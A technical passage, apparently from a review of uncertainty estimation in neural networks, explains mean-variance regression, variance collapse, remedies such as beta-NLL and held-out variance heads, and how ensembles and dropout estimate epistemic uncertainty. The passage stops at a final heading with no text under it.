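Most datasets have few exact repeats, yet mean-variance networks often learn sensible noise levels from them. They can do so because a real network does not choose its outputs at each input independently. As Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, a runaway variance at one input requires a network that can change its prediction there while barely changing it at neighbouring inputs. In a smoother network, neighbouring inputs have to share nearly the same variance. If v is roughly constant over a small region containing k inputs, the loss is lowest at about

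v = (1/k) Σ(yᵢ − m(xᵢ))²

This is the formula for repeats, except that each target has its own predicted mean. Detlefsen and colleagues call the idea a local likelihood, in which the targets around x contribute to the variance estimate at x and closer ones count more.

Subtracting each input's own predicted mean keeps changes in the true mean from inflating the noise estimate. Half the squared difference between two targets at neighbouring inputs averages the noise variance σ² plus half the squared difference between their true means. If the true mean rises by 10 per unit of x and the inputs are 0.1 apart, the slope adds 0.5 to the estimate. If σ² is 0.25, the estimate then averages 0.75, three times the true value. A network that has learned the slope removes this error before it pools the residuals.

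Nix and Weigend tested the approach on artificial data with known noise variance. They drew 1,000 inputs at random from a single interval and generated targets whose noise variance ranged from 0.02 to 1.02. The interval was continuous, so exact repeats were practically impossible and the network had to learn about the noise from targets at neighbouring inputs. They trained the mean first, then fitted the variance on data held back from that step, and finally trained both together. On 100,000 new points, 67.0 per cent of the targets fell within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean and 94.6 per cent within two, close to the 68.3 and 95.4 per cent expected for Gaussian noise.

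The predicted standard deviations had a correlation of 0.55 with the sizes of the actual errors, and even the true noise levels had a correlation of only 0.58. This suggests that the network put the noise in roughly the right places, which those percentages alone could not show because overestimates and underestimates of the noise could cancel. The conditions were favourable, though, because there was only one input variable, the noise changed smoothly, and any stretch of length 0.1 contained about 64 training points.

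Pooling becomes less reliable when any of these conditions fails. If the noise variance switches between 1 and 9 over distances too short for the network to follow, the network will predict about 5 for both. The mean must also fit the signal without following the noise. A curve that is too stiff leaves part of the signal in the residuals, while one that is too flexible removes part of the noise from them. For example, if fitting the mean uses 5 degrees of freedom for every 10 neighbouring targets, the average squared residual will be only about half of σ².

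Close neighbours are also rare when there are many input variables. Suppose 10,000 points are spread evenly over the input space, and two points count as neighbours if they fall in the same box, a tenth of the range wide in every variable. Each box contains about 1,000 points with one input variable, 100 with two and 1 with four. A network can partly reduce this problem by learning which variables do not matter, because inputs that differ only in those variables can serve as approximate repeats.

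Training can make variance estimates worse, because networks usually learn from small random samples of the data, called mini-batches, which may not contain any close neighbours. Detlefsen and colleagues built mini-batches from groups of neighbouring points and weighted the points so that those appearing more often did not count for more overall. They tested this and several other changes on more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, using the spread across years for each calendar day as a reference variance. A standard mean-variance network severely underestimated this variance, and their combined method came closest to it of the models they tried.

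### Training on repeats or on their summaries

When the data do contain exact repeats, one can train on every target separately or first reduce the targets at each input to a few numbers. For the Gaussian loss, three numbers are enough: the count n, the sample mean ȳ and the sample variance s². The sum of squared residuals at an input splits into pure error and the gap between ȳ and the prediction, so the loss there equals

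½ [n log v + ((n − 1)s² + n(ȳ − m)²)/v]

This formula gives exactly the same loss and gradients as the individual targets, but the network processes each input only once. Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016), in *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, derive the corresponding result for Gaussian processes, which predict by comparing a new input with all the observed ones. The saving is much larger there because the computation for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of data points. Patil, Gramacy and colleagues (2025), in *Vecchia approximated Bayesian heteroskedastic Gaussian processes*, model more than nine million simulated lake temperatures with 31 repeats at each input. Grouping the repeats would reduce the computation for an exact fit by a factor of about 30,000, but an exact fit would still be impractical at that scale.

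Keeping only the sample mean of the repeats at each input loses information. If a network is trained on these means as though they were ordinary targets, its variance output learns the variance of a mean, σ²/n, which is a quarter of the noise variance σ² when every input has four repeats.

Another option is to treat each s² as the true noise variance at its input and use it to weight the sample means. Binois and colleagues criticise an earlier method, stochastic kriging, for doing this. That method needs repeats at every input, and its inventors recommended at least ten. With pairs, two readings that agreed exactly would get infinite weight. The sample variances alone also leave out the information about the noise in the gaps (ȳ − m)², which is why Patil and colleagues call them only "partially sufficient". If every input has two targets and the neighbouring data already determine the mean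 well, the gaps contain nearly half of the information about the noise.

That extra information is reliable only if the mean is right. If the mean is held at 3.667, which the earlier straight line predicted for the targets 4, 6, 5 and 5, minimizing the full loss gives a variance of 2.28, compared with the sample variance of 0.667. Training on all the information is more efficient when the mean fits well, but estimating the variance separately from the repeats is safer when the mean may not fit.

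The summary n, ȳ and s² is enough to compute the Gaussian loss, but other losses may need the individual values. For example, the absolute-error loss that Kendall and Gal used for depth depends on Σ|yᵢ − m|, which those three numbers do not determine.

### Classification

A classifier does not need a separate variance output to describe label noise. It computes a score for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A yes-or-no label with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so predicting p for each input also predicts the noise there. The standard loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed class, treats repeats much as the Gaussian loss does. If 7 of 10 people label an image as a cat, the best prediction for that image is 70 per cent. With only one label, a fully flexible network would push the probability of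 that label towards 100 per cent. The loss would then approach zero, whereas the Gaussian loss would fall without limit, but the predicted noise would still approach zero.

Kendall and Gal extended the learned variance to classification. Their network predicts a mean and a variance for each score, draws random scores from these Gaussian distributions, and averages the softmax probabilities over the draws. As in regression, this lets the network reduce the influence of training examples whose labels seem unreliable. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) shows that the ordinary softmax is equivalent to adding random noise of one fixed size to every score and picking the highest, so a learned variance allows that size to change with the input. Collier and colleagues also made the sharpness of the softmax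 adjustable. On a set of small images with deliberately corrupted training labels, this raised accuracy on clean test labels from 85.3 per cent with Kendall and Gal's version to 85.9 per cent.

However, the learned variance of a score does not directly measure label noise, because different combinations of score and variance can give the same class probability. With two classes, a score difference of 2 with no added noise gives a probability of about 88 per cent, and so does an average difference of 4 with noise of standard deviation 2.9. Repeated labels at one input could establish this probability, but not which combination produced it.

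## Why a learned variance can be wrong

The Gaussian loss is lowest at the true mean and noise variance only when averaged over unlimited data, and a network reaches that minimum only if it can represent both functions and training finds them. In practice, some failures of these conditions make the predicted variance too large and others make it too small, and fixing one can make another worse.

### When the mean fits badly

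When the predicted mean m is wrong, the learned variance includes the squared gap (μ − m)² as well as the noise variance. The table shows this for the three-input example when the predicted mean stays on the fitted straight line. At x = 1, for instance, the loss is lowest when the learned variance is 0.5 + 1.778 = 2.278.

| x | Variance of the repeats (divisor n) | Squared gap between their mean and the line | Variance with the lowest loss |
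|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.444 | 0.464 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.778 | 2.278 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.444 | 2.444 |

The learned variance is least accurate where the noise is small. It is 23 times the repeats' variance at x = 0 but only 22 per cent above it at x = 2. It is also almost equal at x = 1 and x = 2, although the repeats' variances differ fourfold. *Position* (2025), a critique of current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, argues more generally that bias in a model distorts its aleatoric estimates as well as its epistemic ones.

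The inflated variance would still give an error bar of about the right width, because the targets at x = 1 lie an average squared distance of 2.278 from the line. A learned variance can therefore predict the size of a model's errors well even if it measures noise poorly.

Stirn and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to compress each image into a short code, reconstruct it, and predict a mean and a variance for every pixel. The images had no added noise, yet the network predicted noticeable variance along the edges of the strokes, where compression loses detail. They then added noise in a rectangular patch, at an angle that depended on the digit, and trained a second network on the noisy images. Subtracting the first network's variances from the second's recovered the patch. The subtraction works if the two networks make similar errors in the mean,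 but it requires a noise-free copy of the data, which few applications have.

### When the mean fits too well

If the predicted mean passes through every training target, nothing stops the predicted variance v from collapsing. When the network outputs the log variance a, the gradient for a is ½(1 − r²/v), where r is the residual. At r = 0 this gradient is ½ whatever the variance, so each gradient descent step lowers a by the same amount and v shrinks exponentially.

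The variance becomes too small well before the fit is perfect. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, gives a formula for the shortfall. Let y be a training target, m the mean that the network predicts at that input after training, and y′ a fresh target at the same input. Then

E[(y′ − m)²] − E[(y − m)²] = 2 Cov(y, m)

The covariance measures how far the prediction follows the noise in the training target. If m is the average of n targets at the input, the covariance is σ²/n. The average squared residual is then σ²(1 − 1/n) for a training target and σ²(1 + 1/n) for a fresh one. The training residual's shortfall below σ² is the maximum-likelihood bias. With σ² = 1, the two values are 0.75 and 1.25 for four targets, and 0 and 2 for a single target.

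Stopping training early limits the collapse but leaves the predicted means less accurate. Regier trained a network to infer 200 hidden quantities from simulated data, using 10,000 examples. The predicted means grew more accurate on new data for 337 passes through the training set, while the predicted variances matched the actual errors steadily less well. The likelihood on held-out data was best at pass 278, when the variances had already deteriorated and the means were still improving. A similar network trained only to predict the mean was more accurate than this one ever was.

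Another remedy is to penalise complexity. Wong-Toi and colleagues use separate networks for the mean and the variance, with weights θ and φ, and minimise

ρL + (1 − ρ)[γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²]

Here L is the Gaussian loss, ρ sets the importance of the data relative to the penalties, and γ is the share of the penalty that falls on the mean. They trained networks over a grid of ρ and γ values and plotted the results as a phase diagram, like a chart of the temperatures and pressures at which a substance is solid or liquid.

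When ρ is close to 0, both outputs are constant and do not depend on the data. At higher ρ, a heavy penalty on the mean keeps it flat, and the variance output then models the whole signal as noise. If the penalty on the mean is light, the mean passes through the training targets and the variance collapses. Both outputs fit sensibly in a fairly narrow region between these extremes. Some of its boundaries are sharp, so a small change in the penalties can turn an overconfident model into one that attributes almost all the variation in the targets to noise.

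A full search over 20 values each of ρ and γ would require training 400 models. To shorten the search, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the networks with smooth functions and studied them with equations from statistical physics. Their analysis suggests that the line ρ = 1 − γ always crosses the region of good settings, which would reduce the search to 20 models. In the extended version of the paper, they prove that a solution exists when both penalties are positive and the predicted variance cannot reach zero. They do not prove that the solution is unique, so different training runs may give different noise estimates.

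Even 20 models are too many when training one takes weeks. Jordahn and colleagues also question whether penalising the mean is the right approach, because very large networks often keep getting more accurate on new data after they fit every training target.

### When training neglects the hard points

The Gaussian loss divides the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, so a residual of 0.5 gives a gradient of 50 where the variance is 0.01 and 0.5 where it is 1. This weighting does harm where the network predicts a large variance only because it has not yet learned the signal. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), which studies datasets with rare target values, calls this problem "optimization laziness".

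The imbalance reinforces itself because larger errors come to produce smaller gradients. Once the variance has adapted to the squared residual r², the mean's gradient has size about r/r² = 1/r. A point with an error of 0.1 then has ten times the influence of a point with an error of 1, whereas under squared-error loss it would have a tenth.

Seitzer and colleagues give a severe example, using the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error learned the curve in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, the network first found roughly the best straight line and then began to fit the curve from the left. The predicted variance fell there, which gave those points more weight, and part of the curve was still unlearned after ten million updates. The points in that part had about a hundredth of the weight they would have had under equal weighting.

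The proposed remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by v^β, where β is a number between 0 and 1. Training treats this factor as a constant, so the network cannot lower the loss by changing the factor. The loss gradient with respect to the mean becomes (m − y)/v^(1−β). Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary loss, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error.

The drawback is that real noise also has less influence on the weights. The last column of the table shows the variance of the combined reading from the two instruments, whose noise variances are 1 and 100, under the weights that each β implies.

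| β | Gradient at variance 0.01 | Gradient at variance 1 | Variance of the combined reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25.25 |

Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. In predicting how a pushed object slides, it reduced the typical error of the predicted mean from 0.0192 to 0.0064. The points that the ordinary loss had neglected were the most important because they recorded the physical interactions. Across 12 standard regression datasets, the accuracy of the mean was statistically tied with the best method on 7 datasets with β = 0.5, compared with 5 for the ordinary loss and all 12 for plain squared error. In estimating depth from photographs, β = 0.5 slightly improved the mean but reduced the average log-likelihood from −4.52 to −7.50.

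The "faithful" method of Stirn and colleagues goes further and guarantees that adding a variance output does not harm the mean. It multiplies the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, which cancels the division by that variance, and it prevents the variance output from changing the layers that both outputs share. The mean then receives exactly the same updates as in a network without a variance output.

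This method had the lowest error in the mean, or tied for it, on all 11 standard datasets, while the ordinary loss did so on only one. On a dataset about the drag of yacht hulls, the method's error was 0.023 and the ordinary loss's was 0.657. The method also had the best calibration on 8 of the 11, but the comparison excluded any model whose mean was significantly worse than a mean-only network's, which removed many competitors. The method guarantees that its mean is neither worse nor better than a mean-only network's. In one of the gene-silencing experiments, β-NLL with β = 0.5 gave a slightly more accurate mean than this method.

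Neither method prevents the variance from collapsing, because both still learn it from training residuals. On a small dataset of Boston house prices, the faithful method had the most accurate mean but an average log-likelihood of −17.4, compared with −2.0 for the ordinary loss, which suggests that it predicted far too little noise at some inputs. Wong-Toi and colleagues found something similar with β-NLL. On concrete-strength data, the mean squared error of its predicted mean averaged 15 over six runs, with a standard deviation of 29, so some runs must have failed completely. Their penalised models averaged 0.11. On power-plant data, the penalised models had no advantage, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.03 for β-NLL. On housing data, their error was 1.22, no better than one would expect from always predicting the average of the standardised targets.

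### When the features leave out the noise

The faithful method risks losing information about the noise, because the mean alone shapes the features that its variance output must use.

Features can also contain information about the noise in a form the variance output cannot use. A typical output layer passes a weighted sum of the features through a softplus, so its variance can only rise or fall steadily along one direction in feature space. If the noise is low for typical inputs and grows in every direction away from them, no choice of weights can fit it.

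Jordahn and colleagues tested how often each problem occurs. They trained networks to predict the mean for 13 different targets, then fitted variance outputs to the features in the last layer and in earlier layers. For all 13, a linear variance output worked better on the best earlier layer than on the last. Using a small neural network instead of a linear output on the last layer closed this gap completely for ten targets and partly for another. For those ten, the last layer still contained the information, but not in a linear form. For the remaining two, enthalpy and the age of a person in a photograph, the results are consistent with the last layer having lost the information. However, the small networks needed a carefully chosen penalty and failed badly without it.

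Giving the variance model the original input also avoids the problem. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) does this with a separate network that receives both the input and the trained model's prediction. The estimated uncertainty rose as the researchers added more noise to the input images. It rose almost as much when they paired the noisy image with the prediction for the clean one, so the network was using the input itself. However, such a network may have to relearn features that the original model already has.

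### Fitting the variance on held-out data

Jordahn and colleagues combine remedies for the last three failures in one procedure. They first train a network to predict the mean with squared error, then freeze it. They run held-out data through the network and record the features at several layers. For each layer, they fit a linear output, or head, that predicts the variance, by minimising the Gaussian loss on the held-out targets. The final prediction averages the heads' Gaussian distributions, which share a mean but differ in variance.

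The network did not fit its mean to the held-out targets, so their residuals have not shrunk. Training the mean separately removes the gradient imbalance, and the earlier layers supply information that the last layer may lack. Unlike Nix and Weigend's procedure, the method has no final phase of joint training, so it also works on large models that someone else has already trained. The researchers also used the held-out data to decide when to stop training the mean, but this should have a much smaller effect than training on them.

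The main test used QM9, a dataset of about 130,000 small molecules with ten computed properties. The researchers trained on 110,000 molecules, held out 10,000 and tested on the rest. They also predicted age from face photographs, house prices in California, and the release year of songs. To make the comparison fair, they used the same held-out data to choose one constant for each model from the older methods, then multiplied all of that model's predicted variances by it. The table shows the average Gaussian loss on test data, where lower is better.

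| Target | Ordinary loss, before rescaling | Ordinary loss, after | β-NLL, before rescaling | β-NLL, after | Held-out heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9: polarisability | 127 | −1.36 | 11.6 | −1.40 | −1.04 |
| QM9: highest occupied orbital energy | 281 | −1.94 | 62.0 | −1.92 | −1.96 |
| QM9: internal energy at absolute zero | 28.5 | −2.93 | 30.1 | −2.86 | −3.46 |
| Age from photographs | 27.4 | 3.37 | 12.1 | 3.32 | 3.25 |
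| California house prices | 0.679 | 0.546 | 0.449 | 0.434 | 0.519 |
| Release year of songs | 3.43 | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Rescaling the predicted variances gives the largest improvement. A loss of 281 means that the squared errors were typically hundreds of times larger than the predicted variances, yet rescaling by a single constant made the model competitive. The ordinary networks had often learned which molecules were harder to predict and got only the scale wrong. The house-price and song models changed little because their training stopped before they could fit every target.

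After rescaling, the held-out heads had the best average loss on nine of the ten QM9 properties, but several margins were tiny. The clear gains were on four closely related energies. For internal energy, the loss was about 0.5 lower than with the best older method, so the model typically assigned the observed value about 1.6 times the probability density. For polarisability, β-NLL was better on both the mean and the variance.

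The method needs little held-out data. For one of the four energies, 200 molecules were enough to beat the older methods. Once the features are stored, it takes about an hour on an ordinary processor, compared with about 16 hours on a graphics processor to train a network from scratch. It also worked on two large chemistry models that were trained on 100 million molecules and could not feasibly be retrained. For one of them, UMA, it reduced the loss from 0.29 with a constant variance to −1.36.

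Averaging the heads makes the predictions robust but their intervals slightly too wide. The 95 per cent intervals contained 96.8 per cent of the test targets. A single head that used all the layers at once had narrower intervals, which contained only 93.2 per cent, and was much less stable on UMA.

These results also cast some doubt on how common the gradient imbalance is. Jordahn and colleagues found that the older methods predicted the mean about as well as a mean-only network, and they suggest that earlier studies may have stopped training too soon because they monitored the likelihood instead of the error of the mean. Regier's training curves are consistent with that explanation, but the sine curve result is not, because that network was still stuck after ten million updates. Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks fit the sine curve better, so the imbalance may matter most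 for small networks or for data with very little noise.

Holding out data leaves less for training, which is a problem when data are scarce. Regier reduces this problem with cross-fitting, which splits the data into ten parts and trains ten mean networks, each on all but one part. The variance model can then learn from every example, using the residual from the network that did not train on it. The average ratio of squared errors to predicted variances should be 1. In three simulated problems, cross-fitting gave ratios within a few per cent of 1 in all cases but one, where the ratio was 1.15. With ordinary training it was as high as 1.51. Cross-fitting takes more compute, because it trains ten mean networks instead of one.

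### Which failures repeated targets cure

Held-out residuals fix the collapse but still contain the error in the predicted mean. QM9 is an extreme case because its targets come from quantum-chemistry calculations, and repeating a calculation for the same arrangement of atoms gives practically the same number. The true noise variance is close to zero, so nearly everything the variance heads learned on QM9 is model error, even though Jordahn and colleagues present their method as a way to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Repeating the calculation for a few molecules would make it obvious that the learned variance is not noise in the targets.

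Repeated targets can show that the mean fits badly, but they do not correct it. At x = 1 in the three-input example, they show that most of the learned variance comes from error in the fitted line, but not which curve would fit better. They do correct the noise estimate at that input.

Other independent information about the noise can serve the same purpose. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026) describes a model that learns nuclear reaction rates from random simulations. The simulation program also reports the statistical variance of each result. After freezing the model, the researchers trained one network to predict this known noise variance and another to predict the variance due to the model's error.

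Repeats only partly prevent the collapse. With two targets per input, the learned variance can still fall to half of σ² on average, and nothing prevents the collapse at inputs with one target. Keeping one repeat out of training is more informative, because it provides the fresh target y′ in Regier's formula at exactly the same input as y.

Repeating every input does not remove the gradient imbalance, because the repeats multiply all the gradients by the same factor. They would make the imbalance easy to detect, though. A flat prediction for the sine curve leaves an average squared residual of 0.08, or a standard deviation of about 0.28, while two targets at the same input typically differ by only 0.014. Repeats can also show that two inputs with almost identical features have very different noise, but a variance head that receives only those features must still give both nearly the same variance.

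The average of real repeats can also replace the noise-free copy that the digit experiment needed. Stirn and colleagues used data on CRISPR-Cas13, a system that silences genes, with several measurements for each genetic sequence. They trained one network on the individual measurements and another on their averages. Comparing the variance outputs suggested that the sequences that silence genes most effectively also have the noisiest measurements. However, an average of n repeats still has a noise variance of σ²/n. If both networks make the same error in the mean, their variances therefore differ by σ²(1 − 1/n), which is only half the noise variance when each sequence has two measurements.

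## Epistemic uncertainty and how it responds to data

A network's variance output describes how targets scatter around its predicted mean, but not how much that mean might have differed with other training data. Most methods estimate this difference by fitting many models and measuring how much their predictions differ. How well this works depends on why the predicted mean is wrong.

### Where the error in the mean comes from

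The predicted mean can be wrong because data are limited, because the model has the wrong form, or because training introduces errors. Networks with different random starting weights usually end up with different predictions, and complexity penalties or early stopping can push all their predictions in the same wrong direction. *Position*, by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, calls the random variation "procedural uncertainty" and the shared error "estimation bias". It also counts a change in conditions between training and use as a separate source of error.

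For squared error, these sources add up. Let f be the prediction at some input, which depends on the training set D and on the random choices made in training, and let f̄ be its average over both. Then

E[(f − μ)²] = (f̄ − μ)² + Var(E[f | D]) + E[Var(f | D)]

The first term is the squared bias, which combines the errors due to the model class with those that training makes every time. The second is the variance between training sets, and the third is the variance between training runs on the same data. Suppose the true mean is 8. Two runs on one training set predict 3 and 5, and two runs on another predict 7 and 9. The average prediction is 6, so the squared bias is 4. The average predictions for the two training sets are 4 and 8, so the variance between sets is 4. The variance between runs on each set is 1. The three terms add up to 9, but someone with only one training set who compared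 its two runs would see only the variance of 1.

More data reduces how much a model's predictions vary from one training set to another. It cannot make a linear model fit a curve, but it can reduce the bias of a neural network. Lahlou and colleagues point out that networks often do not use all their flexibility when data are scarce, so new examples in a badly fitted region can lead the network to learn a function it could already represent.

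### Posteriors and ensembles

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights that represents beliefs before seeing data. It multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the likelihood of the observed targets under that setting, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the posterior, in which settings that fit the data badly have little probability.

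Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so researchers approximate it. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian distribution around one good setting of the weights. Variational inference chooses the distribution closest to the posterior from a simpler family. According to *Position*, both often cover only one of the many separate groups of weight settings that fit the data. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starts, and each network is treated as a plausible explanation of the data.

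Suppose the three mean-variance networks in an ensemble predict means of 2, 3 and 4 and noise variances of 1, 1 and 4 at some input. The aleatoric estimate is the average noise variance, which is 2. The epistemic estimate is the variance of the means around their average of 3, which is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.667, so the total variance is 2.667. Dividing by 3 treats these networks as the whole distribution. To estimate the variance over all the networks that the same procedure could produce, we would divide by 2, which gives an epistemic estimate of 1.

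### What repeats do to a posterior

The effect of repeated targets is easiest to see at a single input. Suppose the prior for the true mean μ(x) is Gaussian with variance t², and the noise is Gaussian with a known variance σ². In this case the reciprocals of the variances add up. The prior contributes 1/t² and each independent target contributes 1/σ², so after n repeats the posterior variance of μ(x) is

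1/(1/t² + n/σ²) = t²σ²/(σ² + nt²)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample mean ȳ, with weight nt²/(σ² + nt²) on ȳ. The table uses t² = 1 and σ² = 4.

| Repeats | Weight on the sample mean | Epistemic variance | Noise variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |

The prior here has the same influence as four extra targets, because σ²/t² = 4. When n is much larger than 4, the epistemic variance is close to σ²/n, the variance of a sample mean.

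Repeats at x reduce the epistemic uncertainty at another input only if the prior links the two. If the true means at the two inputs are independent under the prior, the epistemic variance at the second input stays at 1 however many repeats there are at x. If their correlation is 0.8, 36 repeats at x reduce it to 0.42, and even unlimited repeats could not reduce it below 0.36.

When the noise level is unknown, the aleatoric estimate changes too. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) gives the posterior for the probability that a coin lands heads. If every probability is equally plausible at first, the estimate after N tosses with h heads is p̂ = (h + 1)/(N + 2), and its variance, the epistemic uncertainty, is p̂(1 − p̂)/(N + 3). This variance is 0.083 with no tosses, the value given earlier for a coin of unknown bias. It falls to 0.011 after 10 heads in 20 tosses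 and to 0.002 after 50 in 100. The total variance is 0.25 in all three cases, so the aleatoric estimate rises from 0.167 to 0.239 and then to 0.248.

The prior determines how quickly this happens. Grefsrud and colleagues also consider a prior that puts all its weight on probabilities of 0 and 1. Under this prior, a single toss that lands heads makes the next heads certain, which they consider far too confident. That conclusion would be correct for the trick coin with two identical sides but a serious mistake for a coin of unknown bias.

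### A test for epistemic estimates

These formulas suggest a test for any method meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. The test is to collect independent repeats at one input, retrain the model as they accumulate, and record the epistemic and aleatoric estimates. The epistemic estimate should fall, eventually in proportion to 1/n, while the aleatoric estimate should settle near the sample variance of the repeats. Neither should change much at unrelated inputs.

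The aleatoric estimate can move in either direction before it settles. *JUCAL* (2026), which studies classifiers, reports that extra training data raised the estimate for some examples and lowered it for others, with a slight rise on average. This is consistent with the test because an early estimate of the noise can be poor, so a change in the aleatoric estimate alone does not indicate failure.

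A weaker version of the test enlarges the whole training set instead of repeating particular inputs. An estimate that stays constant as data accumulate fails, unless it was already close to zero. Valdenegro-Toro lists this test as one of the standard ways to evaluate epistemic estimates, and Grefsrud and colleagues used it as one of their checks of six methods on three artificial two-class datasets. In a related check, none of the neural-network methods gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of data far from the training points.

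An ordinary deep ensemble can underestimate epistemic uncertainty from the first target. If all its networks are flexible enough to fit the sample mean exactly at an input, they make the same prediction there after a single target. The epistemic estimate is then already zero, so thirty-five more repeats cannot lower it, whereas the formula gives 0.8 for one target with t² = 1 and σ² = 4.

### Dropout with a fixed rate

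The best-known dispute about this test concerns dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on when making predictions. Each run then switches off different units, and the spread of the predictions serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The method became popular because it needs only one trained network.

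In the same year, Ian Osband objected that this spread need not shrink as data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) restates the argument and corrects one of its derivations. The training loss is an average over the dataset, so if every example is copied the same number of times, the loss, the trained network and its dropout spread all stay the same. Copying examples adds no information, and Osband and colleagues admit that the case is "somewhat contrived". But 1,000 heads and 1,000 tails from independent tosses would also give the same average loss as 10 of each, even though the larger experiment should leave much less uncertainty about the coin.

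Their simplest example is a linear network that predicts the mean of a single quantity. It adds up the outputs of d units and keeps each unit with probability q. If the average prediction is m, the standard deviation of the predictions is

m√((1 − q)/(dq))

With 100 units and q = 0.5, the standard deviation is a tenth of the average prediction m. The formula does not include the number of targets or their variance, so a network whose average prediction is 10 has a standard deviation of 1 whether it learned from ten targets or ten million. If the targets average zero, the standard deviation is zero, even after one observation.

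This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. A sensible strategy is to draw one plausible payout rate for each machine from the posterior and play the machine with the higher draw. As the posterior narrows, the agent almost stops playing the worse machine. Osband and colleagues prove that with fixed-rate dropout, the rate at which the agent plays the worse machine never falls to zero. Their lower bound on this rate is extremely small for large networks, but they describe the bound as very conservative. They also trained a small nonlinear network on increasing amounts of data. Its dropout spread did not converge, while the spread of an ensemble trained on resampled data behaved much more reasonably.

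In the main reply, *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept the point about fixed rates. A network with a fixed rate can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, and weights near zero cannot fit the data. They call this a "degeneracy" and propose learning a separate rate for each layer. Their loss includes a term that favours a rate of 0.5, where dropout is most random. The loss divides this term by the number of training points, so it matters less as data accumulate, and fitting the targets then pushes the rate down. They replace dropout's on-off switch, through which training cannot compute gradients, with a continuous variable that is usually close to 0 or 1.

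Gal and colleagues tested this on the line y = 2x + 8 with a noise variance of 1. As the data grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the epistemic estimate fell and the aleatoric estimate approached 1, as they should. The learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, proves for linear regression that the best dropout rate tends to zero with unlimited data, and that the spread then disappears.

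Learning the dropout rate makes the epistemic estimate respond to data, but does not ensure that it has the right size. In the thesis version of the experiment, the epistemic standard deviation fell slowly and was still above 0.5 with 10,000 points. If the relation had been known to be a straight line, the exact posterior would have had a standard deviation of about 0.014. A flexible network should be less certain than that, but the difference is large. Osband and colleagues make a related objection, that learning the rate does not guarantee how quickly the approximation improves. The thesis also describes a case in which a rate of 0.5 gave a better value of the training objective, even though the model predicted new data better without dropout.

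Osband and colleagues propose a different remedy, an ensemble in which each member adds a trainable network to a second network with fixed random weights. The members train on targets with fresh random noise added, and a penalty limits how far the trainable part can move. In the example with t² = 1, σ² = 4 and four repeats, each member's prediction settles halfway between the average of its noisy targets and its random starting value. The average and the starting value each have a variance of 1 across the ensemble, so the predictions have a variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, which matches the formula. At an unrelated input, the members keep their random starting values and the variance stays at 1.

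Osband and colleagues prove that this method matches the exact posterior for linear models with Gaussian noise. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. The method also requires a value for σ² to set how much noise to add to the targets, and this can be estimated from repeats.

### Collecting data where the models are uncertain

*Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (Ansari, Seidel and Babaei, 2025) distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by their response to new data. Each network in the ensemble predicts a lower and an upper quantile, where a quantile is the value below which a chosen fraction of the targets fall. The distance between the two quantiles estimates the noise, and disagreement among the networks estimates epistemic uncertainty.

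Both estimates can be wrong when data are scarce. Each network trains on a different sample of the data. In a noisy region with few points, the networks therefore fit different noise, and their disagreement makes aleatoric uncertainty look epistemic. In a region with no data, the predicted quantiles are arbitrary, so the distance between them can indicate noise where there is none.

The procedure therefore rescales the two estimates, adds them and marks every region where the sum is high. The researchers then collect more data in those regions, retrain the ensemble and repeat. They classify uncertainty that disappears as epistemic and what remains as aleatoric.

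They first tried this on an artificial function of two variables, with two regions without data and two with added noise. At the start, the epistemic estimate was high in all four regions. Within two rounds of data collection, only the noisy regions remained uncertain. The second problem was to predict a simulated robot arm's position from its joint settings. The simulation had no noise, but the training data omitted a range of angles for one joint, and the ensemble wrongly predicted aleatoric uncertainty there. After four rounds, that uncertainty had disappeared.

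These are small demonstrations in which new data are very easy to obtain. In practice, one often wants to separate the two kinds of uncertainty before deciding where to measure, but this procedure separates them only after the measurements. It could also lead one to attribute a poor model's errors to noise. If the model is too inflexible to fit a curve, the targets will keep scattering around its predictions however much data one adds, and the estimated uncertainty in that region will stay high. A few repeated targets at exactly the same input would reveal the mistake, because they would differ much less from one another than from the prediction.

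### When models agree on a wrong answer

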